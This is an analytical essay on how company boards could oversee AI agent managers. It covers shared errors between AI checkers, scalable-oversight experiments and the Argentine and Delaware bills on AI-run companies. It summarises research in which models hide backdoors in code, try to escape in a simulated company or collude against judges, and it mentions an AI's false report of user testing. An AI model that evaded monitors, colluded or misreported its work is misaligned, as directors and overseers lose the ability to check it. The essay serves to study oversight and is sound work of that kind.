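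The model is theoretical, and an agent manager may not fear dismissal as a person does. But directors in the model learn of a problem only when the chief executive tells them. An adviser that reads the company's records directly would remove this restriction, so its access to data may matter more than its intelligence.

### Who chooses, pays for and configures the adviser

The adviser therefore needs its own connection to the company's accounts, complaints, test results and activity logs, not an extract that management prepares. It should be able to read these records but not change them. The directors should receive an alert when a data source stops supplying records. Otherwise managers could move complaints to a new system, and the board would take the lack of warnings from the adviser to mean that all was well.

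The board must also choose the adviser and control its budget. American law already requires something similar for outside auditors. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a listed company's audit committee, not its management, has been responsible for appointing the auditor and setting its fees. The company still pays, but a supplier that wants to keep the contract has to satisfy the directors.

Management must not configure the adviser either, because a single setting could hide large losses from the board. If managers told it to report only losses above $10 million, it would leave out twenty losses of $9 million each, or $180 million in total. Nor should managers be able to read the directors' questions before a meeting. Part-time directors can't maintain such a system themselves, so they would need an outside firm or a few staff who answer only to the board.

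Lloyds Banking Group does not seem to meet these conditions. In April 2026 it became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of large British companies, to acknowledge using an AI agent for board work. According to Birchall, executives and directors both use the agent to plan agendas and analyse issues before meetings. The agent may well improve their discussions, but because executives use it too, it is a poor way for directors to check on them.

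Direct access may also lead human managers to write less down and settle sensitive matters by telephone, because they know that software reads everything. This is less of a problem with an agent manager if the company logs the agent's activity automatically and the agent cannot edit the log.

### Depending on the adviser instead

Directors who no longer rely on management's summary may rely on the AI adviser's instead. In that case, whoever builds the adviser gains the influence that management loses. Freebairn fears that AI could become a new source of groupthink, and asks how anyone can test whether an algorithm is right. In a study by the software company SAP, which Bana and Julka cite, about 74% of executives had more confidence in business advice from AI than in advice from colleagues or friends. The governance scholar David Larcker warns in Prince's article that boards can also be too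 deferential to human specialists.

In an invented example, management's papers leave out ten serious matters a year. Directors who read carefully would find three of them, and the adviser would find seven. The table is based on the assumption that the directors and the adviser miss matters independently.

| How the directors work | Matters found if the adviser works | Matters found if it has failed unnoticed |
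|---|---|---|
| Read carefully, without an adviser | 3 | 3 |
| Read carefully and use the adviser | 7.9 | 3 |
| Rely on the adviser alone | 7 | 0 |

While the adviser works, the directors' own reading adds less than one matter a year, so busy directors will be tempted to stop reading. If they stop and the adviser then fails, they are worse off than if they had never had one.

But directors who rely entirely on a working adviser still find more than twice as much as they would alone. The objection is strongest when the board cannot tell whether the adviser works. Directors can easily check an omission the adviser reports, such as a missing test result, by opening the result and reading it. To check whether the adviser is right when it reports nothing, the board could have someone plant five omissions each quarter. An adviser that normally finds 70% of them would miss all five only about once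 in 400 quarters, so the board would spot a complete failure at the next quarterly test.

The directors can also replace an adviser much more easily than an agent manager, because the adviser doesn't run anything and the business continues as usual while they look for another. It is better for the board to depend on a system it can easily test and dismiss than to depend on management, though this reply is weaker if the adviser misses the same problems as the agent it checks.

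The directors remain legally responsible whichever system they rely on. Delaware protects directors by statute when they rely on experts, but it is doubtful that this protection would cover an AI adviser.

### Confidential papers and discoverable records

In Prince's article, the lawyer and company director Bob Profusek warns that a director who pastes an 80-page memo into a public chatbot may break a confidentiality agreement. If the memo describes an unannounced deal, pasting it could also lead to insider trading problems. A closed system like the one Samruk-Kazyna describes reduces the risk of exposing papers to outsiders, but it does not by itself stop management from seeing what directors ask.

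Profusek also advises boards never to record their meetings for AI to write up, because an opponent in a lawsuit could demand the transcript. An opponent might also be able to demand the adviser's findings. Boeing's shareholders used internal records to argue that directors had ignored a warning. If an adviser flags 300 matters and the directors read 20, the other 280 could become evidence against them. Some boards may respond by asking the adviser to flag less, which would protect the directors but harm the company. A short list in order of importance, with a note of what the directors did about each item, would be safer for both.

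## Whether a board's AI can check management's AI

A board's AI adviser that can read all of a company's records still has to recognise mistakes. Directors may not be able to tell whether it has done so if management's AI is more capable than they are. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The paper found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did better on difficult tasks than either the people or the assistant did alone.

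More recent experiments often use a second AI system as the checker. This checker usually catches some errors, but fewer than one would expect from its own accuracy, because AI systems tend to make the same mistakes.

### The arithmetic of shared errors

Suppose management's AI errs on 5% of decisions and the board's AI misses 10% of errors. If those misses are unrelated to what caused the errors, 0.5% of all decisions are uncaught errors.

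Now suppose that half of the errors have a cause that both systems share, such as an outdated tax rule that both learned in training, and that the board's AI misses all of these. They make up 2.5% of decisions. The board's AI also misses a tenth of the other errors, which adds 0.25%, so the total is 2.75%. For an agent manager that makes 1,000 decisions a day, uncaught errors rise from 5 a day to 27 or 28. In general:

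uncaught errors = error rate × [shared part + (1 − shared part) × miss rate]

| Errors with a shared cause | Uncaught if the checker misses 10% of the rest | Uncaught if it misses 5% of the rest |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 0.25% |
| A quarter | 1.63% | 1.44% |
| Half | 2.75% | 2.63% |
| All | 5.00% | 5.00% |

If half of the errors made by management's AI have causes that the board's AI shares, making the board's AI twice as good at finding the other errors hardly helps. Reducing the shared portion from half to a quarter removes about 40% of the uncaught errors. Even a mediocre checker that misses 30% of errors would leave an uncaught error rate of only 1.5% if it shared no causes of error with management's AI.

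If the board's AI adviser and management's AI make errors for the same reasons, the board's tests of its adviser can also be misleading. Errors that people invent and plant for a test probably won't have those shared causes. The adviser would then find 90% of the planted errors while missing 55% of the real ones.

### How often AI systems make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. One of their datasets contained 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a larger dataset with more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

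These percentages can't replace the invented "half" in the example above, because they measure how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often one would approve the other's decision. But they do make the assumption of independent errors look unrealistic.

Pairs of models agreed on wrong answers more often when they came from the same developer. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same link between accuracy and shared errors among 130 models, comparing each only with models from other developers.

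Goel and colleagues had to allow for the fact that good models agree mostly because both are right. Two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The measure they built on counts only the agreement beyond that:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

If the two models were in fact both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, their similarity would be 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. The researchers' version also depends on which wrong answer each model gives and how confident it is.

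This trend is awkward for boards because directors will rely more on AI checkers as management's AI becomes harder to follow, and by then the checkers may be less independent of it. Both studies used models that are now well behind the best available, so current systems could share even more errors.

Forecasting is closer to a board's work than answering multiple-choice questions is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical in pattern. The paper cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for human forecasters.

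Asking one system repeatedly adds almost nothing. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested small models on rough numerical estimates and found a correlation of 0.91 between the errors in two answers from the same model. Averaging n answers whose errors have correlation r is equivalent to averaging n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r) independent answers, so 30 answers from one model were equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

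Different models had a correlation of 0.59. By the same formula, ten of them would be worth 1.6 independent estimates, and adding more could not raise that above 1.7. Ten people whose errors had a correlation of 0.2 would be worth about 3.6. The human figure comes from other tasks, so the comparison is rough, but a board that replaced ten directors' judgement with ten AI systems could easily lose variety.

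### AI judges prefer similar models

Goel and colleagues also had nine AI models each judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 hard questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges tended to give higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled theirs, with an average correlation of 0.84. The higher scores were partly deserved, because accurate models tended to resemble the judges. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

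In one case, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct, and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

A board's AI could approve management's mistakes without deliberately favoring management's AI. A model judging answers without an answer key marks an answer as right if it would have given the same one, so it accepts mistakes it would have made itself. Kim and colleagues found that such judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same developer. The judges also underrated more accurate models, because a judge that is wrong about a question will mark the right answer as wrong. A board's AI could therefore also object to management's good decisions.

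A judge might still prefer its own family's answers because they are better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes attempts to separate favouritism from quality, including one that adjusted for quality and still found a family bias. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they showed only a correlation. To show a cause, someone would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

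### Checking a more capable system

A checker may also fail because management's AI outclasses it. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this with four games in which one model tries to get past another. They rated the models on the Elo scale from chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
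|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden opponent in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a flaw that a model hid in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

The overseer's success rate looks much higher in Debate than in the other games only because guessing is right half the time. Success generally fell further as the gap grew. The estimates also favor the overseer because they allow a chain of supervision, in which a weak system checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one still.

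Engels and colleagues calculated these figures from trend lines, and the models were acting out assigned roles. In the code game, more capable models succeeded more often mainly because they wrote flaws that worked, not because they hid them better. An agent manager that makes honest mistakes should also be easier to check than an opponent told to win. But if an agent concealed something, a much weaker adviser would be a poor safeguard.

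A board wants its AI to be about as capable as management's AI but to make different mistakes. These aims conflict because the most capable models make the most similar mistakes.

### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate might let a weaker judge supervise stronger systems. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge decides between them. Proponents hope that false claims are harder to defend than to expose, so the judge only needs to follow the argument.

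*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people in total. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. Participants chose between two statements before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI expert argued for one answer, which might be the wrong one, accuracy did not improve. Directors who hear only management's case are in much the same position as the people who heard one expert.

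Groups did best when their members voted and confident votes counted for more, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Guessing would have given 50%, and the researchers had arranged for about half of the participants to start with a false belief about the topic. Discussing the debate with other participants did not raise accuracy further. A board that used weighted voting would still be wrong about a third of the time on questions this hard.

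Debate helped AI judges less. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance. None of the three small models improved, and one fell from 72% to 48%. Directors who use debate should probably judge it themselves rather than leave that to a small AI model. If they do use a panel of AI judges, a mix of models helps. Seven judges drawn from several models became more accurate by deliberating (58% to 64%), while seven copies of one model did not.

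Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, a critic responded, and a weaker model decided whether the solution was right. The critic helped in three of five pairings, where it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. Five pairings are too few to prove a rule. But further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, which suggests that a board could obtain just one independent critique of a proposal, then have someone verify the critique's specific claims.

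A debate between two copies of one model, as in Carro and colleagues' experiments, may never reveal a mistake that both copies make. Engels and colleagues also warn that advanced systems might side with each other against the judge.

### A different developer, different data and a narrower question

The simplest way to reduce shared errors is to buy the checker from a different developer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine sets of problems. Checking helped most when the two models came from different families and least when a model checked its own answers. More capable models were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family. In Anthropic's shop, the AI chief executive and the agent it supervised were the same model, the arrangement in which checking helped least in these tests.

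Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in computer code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by another developer's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well, so the gain may have come from that model's ability rather than its being different. The study is a single-author preprint, and even the mixed pair of reviews missed more than four errors in ten.

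Using a different brand of AI does not guarantee independence. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although neither company had announced a connection. The benefit of using a different model family also varies. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reports error correlations of 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them for models that interpret images, but *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* found no clear difference. A board should at least ask both suppliers which underlying model they use.

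Different data may matter more. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) proves that a checker's accuracy is limited by how much good and bad cases differ in what it can see. If a false report looks exactly like a true one, no checker can score above zero on J, the measure used earlier for board votes, however intelligent it is. The false report of user testing at HurumoAI was close to this case.

In Xu's experiments, AI models judged whether an assistant had given one customer another customer's data. When the leaked detail could plausibly have been the customer's own, nine models did no better than chance. Six models made no mistakes when they received the correct record and a rule for comparing it with the answer, but averaged only 68% when they received the record without the rule.

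Asking a narrower question can make an AI checker more accurate. Some leaks were obvious, such as a blood group in place of a delivery address, but the nine models averaged only 58.9% on them. When Xu told the models to check whether the detail was the right kind for the field, they averaged 83.8%, which raised J from 0.18 to 0.68. A 20-line program got every case right. A board could therefore ask whether each supplier payment matches a delivery, rather than asking its adviser whether a report is reliable, and it may not need AI to answer.

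A narrow question misses problems outside its scope. In another of Xu's tests, a check of one field caught 99.7% of the leaks in that field but only 1.4% of those elsewhere. A check for any difference caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere, but it also flagged 75.7% of the harmless answers. Directors would do better with several narrow questions, chosen to cover what could seriously damage the company.

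### Testing the two systems on the company's own decisions

None of these experiments followed a company for months while its AI managers made decisions with real money at stake. Researchers could mark most answers immediately, whereas directors may wait years to learn whether an acquisition was a mistake. The checkers also did not have to stay alert through a long run of good decisions, or judge plans whose harm builds up slowly. AI developers don't seem to have supplied the missing evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading developer using scalable oversight methods such as debate in production.

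For routine decisions, a board can test for itself whether its checker tends to miss the errors that management's AI makes. Suppose it takes 1,000 past decisions with known results, 50 of which were errors by management's AI, and has the checker review them without seeing the results. A checker that misses about 5 of the errors is probably close to independent. If it misses 27, chance is very unlikely to explain it, and the board should look for a shared cause. Because the test uses real mistakes, it avoids the weakness of invented ones, but it cannot include mistakes that nobody has discovered. The board would need to repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model, because an update could give the two systems a new shared blind spot.

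## Argentina's automated company: a human administrator required by law

A board can test its AI systems only if someone on it orders the tests and acts on the results. In May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Argentina's Senate a bill that would recognise companies that have no employees and are run by AI. Corporate lawyers say such a company would still need a human administrator, but the bill requires little of that person.

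### What Milei announced and what the bill contains

Federico Sturzenegger, Milei's minister for deregulation, announced the plan at an investment fair. He predicted that AI agents would account for 90% of GDP within ten years, and imagined an Argentina with 50 million people and 500 million agents paying taxes there. El Cronista, an Argentine business newspaper, pointed out that existing law does not recognise a company without people behind it, and asked who would go to prison if an AI committed fraud.

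Milei took the idea to the *Financial Times* in June. According to CNA, a Singapore news outlet, he proposed "non-human corporations" with no human staff, run by robots or AI agents that would "exercise independent judgment in unpredictable environments". The Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari warned in response that giving AI too much power might make companies less accountable. Tomeo (2026), in *Milei vs. Harari*, also reports the objection that nobody can send an AI to prison, and adds that innovation does not justify weakening legal principles that have worked for decades.

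The bill is less radical than Milei's article. It has 277 articles and would replace the 1972 companies law. Article 14, which MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades* quotes, defines an automated company as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no employees or other human resources for its ordinary operation. The company would have to state in its charter that it is automated and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, according to El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar*. If its software harmed someone, the company would have to pay from its own assets.

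Under article 14 of the bill, the company would hold the assets and debts, as any company does now, and the AI would own nothing. EFE's *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (2026) nonetheless describes the bill as giving AI legal personality.

Diego Duprat, a law professor who helped write the bill, told CNA that automated companies already exist in some forms, such as supermarkets without cashiers. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, called the proposal bold but thought dispensing "with human agency entirely" would be "too wild a first step". He thinks the bill mostly recognises that someone might run a business without staff. A proposal in Delaware would go further and do without a board.

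Duprat's comparison to a supermarket without cashiers understates the bill's scope. Such a supermarket still has managers who choose its suppliers and set its prices, but article 14 would also cover a company whose AI agents did that work.

### Who has to be human

CNA reports that an automated company would need a human administrator to oversee its operations. Its administrators could use AI to make decisions but would still have to supervise the outcome.

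According to iProfesional's *El Gobierno propone empresas sin empleados operadas por inteligencia artificial*, computer scientists at the University of Buenos Aires read the original bill differently and concluded that it even allowed AI agents to replace people on the board. On that reading, the law would not guarantee that any human is in charge.

Sturzenegger answered that an automated company is a subtype of the ordinary corporation and has all the same duties, and that only the operational work passes to software, according to Infobae's *Bullrich anunció cambios a la iniciativa de Sturzenegger sobre Sociedades* (2026). But article 14 applies to a company "of any of the types" in the law, so the rules for corporations would not cover every automated company.

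The bill is clearer about decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), which run partly or wholly on code recorded on a blockchain, a ledger shared among many computers. Article 260 requires a DAO's administrators to be human and to appear in the public register. The government could have repeated that requirement in article 14 if it wanted the same for automated companies.

Some reports also mentioned a human with unlimited liability. Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina’s AI-run companies plan still can’t do without humans*, attributes this to legal analyses of the draft and says it applies to DAOs. The person is the promoter, who sets up the DAO and is liable for its obligations at formation. That liability ends once the DAO is properly registered, so a customer ruined by its code after that could not claim against the promoter merely for having founded it.

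After registration, the customer could claim against the DAO's own assets. Its administrators would also be liable for deliberate wrongdoing, for abusing their powers, and for breaking the law, the charter or their instructions. An administrator who never checked what the code was doing might escape liability, unless a court treated that neglect as a breach of the law.

### The responsible person might be another company

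Senators from allied parties were reluctant to support a bill that left responsibility so unclear. On 19 August Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing party in the Senate, announced a change. La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado* quotes her as saying that the administration of an automated company should include "at least" one legal person competent enough to control automated systems.

The competence requirement would be an improvement, because a person who cannot understand a warning is unlikely to act on it. In law, though, a "legal person" is normally an organisation, such as a company. Bullrich may have misspoken, since she also spoke of "physical" people and human control. But El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reports that the responsible party could be either a human or a legal person, while El Cronista's sources expected identifiable humans.

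If the final text allows a company to serve as administrator, automated company A could appoint company B, which could also be automated. Someone with a claim against A would find B in the register, and behind B perhaps a third company. The law could prevent this by requiring every chain of administrators to end with a named human, or by copying Britain's rule that every company must have at least one human director.

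### People who lend their names

A human administrator can also be one in name only. Nominee directors, whom Argentines call *prestanombres* (name-lenders), hold office in companies that other people run. Some have a legitimate purpose, such as satisfying a rule that a company must have a local director. Others sign a power of attorney that hands their authority back to the owner, then sign whatever the owner sends them.

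In 2012 *The Guardian* and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists identified 28 nominee directors who had served more than 21,500 companies between them, an average of about 770 each. A nominee who held 770 posts at once and worked 2,000 hours a year could give each company about two and a half hours.

Suppose an automated company's agent manager makes 1,000 decisions a day and one in a thousand is bad. The administrator reads a random sample, spending one minute on each.

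| Companies per administrator | Hours per company each year | Decisions read | Chance of reading at least one bad decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 120,000 | Almost 100% |
| 40 | 50 | 3,000 | 95% |
| 250 | 8 | 480 | 38% |
| 770 | 2.6 | 156 | 14% |

The administrator with 770 companies would usually see none of the roughly 365 bad decisions made at a given company in a year. Even the administrator with 40 companies would see only about three per company, and might not recognise them as bad.

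An administrator can also supervise by setting limits, as well as by reading a sample. One administrator could reasonably serve hundreds of companies if they were small and nearly identical. For example, if a chain put each of its vending machines in a separate company, the same spending limit would work for all of them, though it would not work for 770 unrelated businesses.

Ireland generally limits a person to 25 directorships, and India to 20. Neither article 14 nor Bullrich's proposed change sets such a limit for automated companies. If only 1% of the 500 million agents Sturzenegger forecasts had a company each, and each company received one hour of human attention a week, Argentina would need 130,000 full-time administrators. Without a minimum standard, a few firms could supply administrators in name only at a much lower cost.

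Liability does not always make nominees careful. Weavering, a hedge fund in the Cayman Islands, collapsed in 2009. Its directors were the founder's brother and stepfather, who had signed documents for years while doing almost nothing to supervise the fund. In 2011 a court ordered them to pay $111 million. An appeal court reversed the order in 2015 because the fund's rules protected directors from liability for anything short of wilful neglect, and the court did not find that proven.

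The comparison with nominees is also limited because an automated company may have only software behind its nominal administrator. A nominee usually stands in for a person who really runs the company, and courts can hold that person responsible once someone finds them. With an automated company, a court could look for whoever configured the software, but that might be a supplier that has hundreds of customers and never made a decision for this company.

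Requiring a named human administrator therefore only partly answers Harari's objection. A judge could send the administrator to prison, but that threat protects the public only if the administrator could have prevented the harm. Punishing someone who had no access to the system would not help the next administrator control it.

### What real supervision would require

More than 30 Argentine organisations made a similar complaint in a letter to Bullrich in September. Infobae's *Organizaciones civiles le pidieron a Patricia Bullrich eliminar las sociedades automatizadas* (2026) reports their view that the bill would allow companies run by algorithms with only a "nominal" legal representative and no documented human supervision. They want the Senate to delete article 14 and the articles on DAOs. They also want it to rewrite article 102, on companies' use of AI, so that a person must authorise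 any significant action in advance and the company must document it.

The main difference between their proposal and the bill is timing. An administrator who supervises outcomes may learn of an illegal contract only when the other side sues, whereas one who must approve it first has a chance to stop it. But prior approval works only if few enough actions count as "significant" for a person to read them all. An administrator who had to approve 200 payments a day could end up signing them unread, as Cigna's doctors did with claims. If the company's own software decided which actions were significant, a dangerous one might never reach the administrator.

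The administrator would also need the practical means to stop the system. Someone who runs a company normally has the legal authority to switch off its software, but that authority doesn't help if only the supplier has the password or if nobody can take over the work. DAOs can be even harder to stop, because some blockchain programs are designed so that nobody can change them once they are running. The registered administrator could then be answerable for code that they cannot control.

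Alejandro Ramírez, who heads the agency that registers companies in Buenos Aires, sees less need for this kind of intervention. He told senators that protocols, the code that runs DAOs, are amoral. In his account, a protocol will not commit a crime unless someone programs it to, and one programmed to obey the law will always do so. The registries could therefore control the code itself.

That argument, like Möslein's hope of checking a robot's code in advance, suits programs made of written rules better than agents built on language models. The Buenos Aires computer scientists warn that current AI systems cannot be guaranteed to follow the goals or rules they are given in every situation. They also warn that audits and monitoring are weakest in situations the developers did not foresee, which are what Milei's phrase "unpredictable environments" describes.

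The researchers also warn that the people responsible may cut back on supervision if they are too far removed from the consequences of automated decisions. Article 14 makes this more likely by limiting compensation to the company's own assets. The same problem led Armour and Eidenmüller to propose compulsory insurance for self-driving subsidiaries. The organisations that wrote to Bullrich likewise want any future law on AI-run companies to require insurance and audits.

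iProfesional's *¿Puede una empresa dejar sus decisiones en manos de la inteligencia artificial?* advises companies not to wait for the law. It recommends naming a person for each important decision, keeping records of how the systems work, reviewing contracts with suppliers and auditing continuously. Its most demanding condition is that someone must always be able to explain why the company made a particular decision. A professional name-lender could not meet it.

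### Where the bill stands

The Senate's General Legislation committee began its hearings on 24 June and resumed them in August. Duprat told senators the bill was modern and balanced, according to El Día Online's *El Senado retomó debate sobre la reforma de la Ley de Sociedades*. Ricardo Nissen, who twice ran the registration agency under earlier governments, said the bill's main purpose was to free business owners of all responsibility, according to La Nación's *Senado*, which also recounts his long feud with Bullrich. The Argentine Industrial Union, the main manufacturers' association, asked the government to remove automated companies and DAOs from the bill.

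In their letter, the organisations say that even Emiliano Kargieman, who defended autonomous companies before the committee, thought they needed more regulation than traditional ones. They also say that Sturzenegger called the plan an "experiment" and that the government rejected all 17 minimum conditions proposed at the first hearing. These are opponents' accounts, but the government did later agree to change the text.

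The experts EFE interviewed in late September called the bill a leap into the void that would turn Argentina into a "laboratory of artificial impunity". Their criticism is strongest if the law accepts a nominal administrator or another company as the responsible person, and would be weaker if senators required a competent human with enough time, access to the records and the means to stop the system.

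The government hopes the law will attract investment, but in July the president's office told CNA that no company or investment was yet tied to the bill. One lawyer in Buenos Aires province had, however, received more than a dozen enquiries. Bullrich's promised amendment had not appeared when C5N's *Distintas ONGs piden frenar las sociedades automatizadas* covered the letter in September. A separate bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and has "human responsibility" in its title. In late October iProfesional described the legislative debate as open, and the Senate does not appear to have voted on the government's bill.

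## Delaware's Artificial Intelligence Company: no board at all

A draft bill in Delaware goes further than Argentina's and would create a company with neither a human administrator nor a board. An AI agent would manage this Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), and a single member, roughly its owner, would fund it. The 2 June draft, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, 2026), would at first allow AICs only in a regulatory sandbox, a temporary trial in which officials can exempt approved companies from some state rules.

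### From companies without members to a draft bill

In the mid-2010s Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, described a way to put software in control of an ordinary limited liability company (LLC). Someone forms the company, signs an operating agreement (its internal rules) that commits the company to follow the software's decisions, and then withdraws, leaving it with no members. Other scholars doubted that courts would accept this, partly because many statutes dissolve an LLC that has no members.

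John Nay, who runs the legal AI firm Norm Ai, and the law professor Daniel Gervais took up the idea in a 2023 article in *Science*. According to *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026), they argued that the laws of several states do not clearly stop an AI agent from running a company with no human in charge. Nay wrote the 2026 piece with Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's Secretary of State, whose department registers companies.

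In 2025 Delaware adopted a joint resolution to prepare an AI sandbox, but the sandbox itself would need legislation, according to the Delaware Department of State's *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (2025). At the time, Patibanda-Sanchez thought an agent probably could not start an ordinary LLC because the process has too many "human touches", Government Technology reported. A subcommittee of the state's AI Commission then worked on the idea for about a year, with John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer in Wilmington, as the main drafter. In April 2026 the investor Mark Cuban suggested that a state should let people form companies using an AI agent, and Governor Matt Meyer answered "On it!", according to Spotlight Delaware.

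The draft rules out Bayern's method, because an AIC must have exactly one member and dissolves if it has none. An AIC can't be the member of another AIC, but it can own property, and no clause stops it from owning an LLC that is the member of a second AIC. The sandbox's gatekeepers would have to watch for such chains. The member must name a human representative, who receives legal papers and can act for it, but the draft does not require this person to supervise the agent.

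### Instructing, replacing and stopping the agent

Section 81-301 of the draft puts the agent in charge of the business but requires it to follow the operating agreement. A member could therefore use the agreement to set a spending limit or ban certain contracts. It is less clear whether the member could reserve powers, such as a veto over purchases above $1 million. The agreement may define the member's rights, but it may not override section 81-301, so a court could treat the veto as one of those rights or as an unlawful attempt to take over management.

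The member may also change the agent's "structure, abilities, and training", as long as the operating agreement still describes them correctly. No board has that power over a human chief executive. A member that thought its agent was giving too many refunds, for example, could have it retrained. A member that rents its model from an AI developer could probably change only the instructions and tools.

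No clause expressly lets the member dismiss the agent. But the draft defines the manager as the agent the member has designated, so the member can presumably designate a different one. If an AIC has no agent, the member must run the business itself and appoint a new agent within 30 days. After 30 days without one, the Court of Chancery can dissolve the company. A member that no longer trusts any AI manager would therefore have to close the AIC, because it could not hire a person to run it permanently.

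The member can legally dissolve the AIC at any time. Applicants to the sandbox must also swear that they have the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent, and describe their emergency measures, but they do not have to demonstrate either. Knight Capital's technicians could have disconnected their trading system too, but they had no instructions on when to do it.

### Whether the member has to look

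The agent must document every action in a signed record. The member may read any record the AIC keeps, but nothing expressly requires the member to do so. The draft defines an AI agent as software that works "without routine human supervision or intervention", so close daily supervision would not fit the kind of company it describes.

The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care. Delaware's judges derived directors' duty of oversight from similar general duties, so they might require a member to monitor its agent. That duty would be hard to enforce, because only the member may sue in the AIC's name, and it is unlikely to sue itself. If the AIC failed, a bankruptcy trustee might be able to bring the claim. The operating agreement cannot excuse bad faith or wilful misconduct, but it could apparently excuse carelessness, and a court might well treat not reading the log as carelessness.

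The member's other reason to supervise is the risk of being liable for what the agent does, though the member would not normally have to pay the AIC's debts. If the AIC had enough capital at the time, a claimant could not make the member pay just by arguing that the AIC was its instrument. The member could therefore instruct its agent without automatically losing this protection, which removes one reason not to intervene. The draft makes exceptions for fraud, wilful violations of law and business outside the AIC's stated purpose.

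| What happens | The member's likely position under the June draft |
|---|---|
| The agent breaks a contract within the AIC's purpose, and the member never read the log | Protected |
| The member tells the agent to deceive a customer | Liable |
| The member reads in the log that the agent is deceiving customers and lets it continue | Unclear, because a court would have to decide whether the member "used" the AIC for fraud |
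| The agent does business outside the AIC's purpose, and the member never looked | Liable if it should have known |
| The member runs the AIC between agents and carelessly injures someone | Possibly liable for its own conduct |

A member that has read about the deception in the log will find it harder to deny using the AIC for fraud than one that has never opened the log, so members have a reason not to look. The draft presumes that the agent and the AIC know whatever the agent's data contains, but not that the member does. The member must also document its own actions in signed records, so intervening leaves evidence that ignoring the log does not. The rule on business outside the stated purpose is better designed, because a member cannot escape it by staying ignorant of something it should have known. A member could reduce its risk under this rule by choosing a broad purpose, though the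 draft requires a "reasonably detailed" one.

The capital rules may affect the member's behaviour more than any of these exceptions. An AIC must hold a minimum amount of cash, set by the Secretary of State, and its assets must exceed its liabilities by more than that amount. The member must add money whenever the AIC needs it to stay adequately capitalised, and its creditors can enforce that obligation.

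Suppose an AIC with $250,000 owes $5 million after an accident. Read literally, the rule would require the member to add about $5 million, which would largely defeat the protection in the rest of the draft. But under another clause, the member is not liable for the AIC's debts "by way of contribution or otherwise" merely because it is the member. A court would have to decide which clause prevails.

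Suppose also that having someone read the log costs $20,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of such an accident from 2% to 1%. A member that could lose only $250,000 would save $2,500 a year on average, so it would not pay for the reading. A member that had to cover the full $5 million would save about $50,000 and would pay for it. Legislators could probably improve supervision more by resolving this conflict in favour of creditors than by requiring more records, though fewer companies might then apply.

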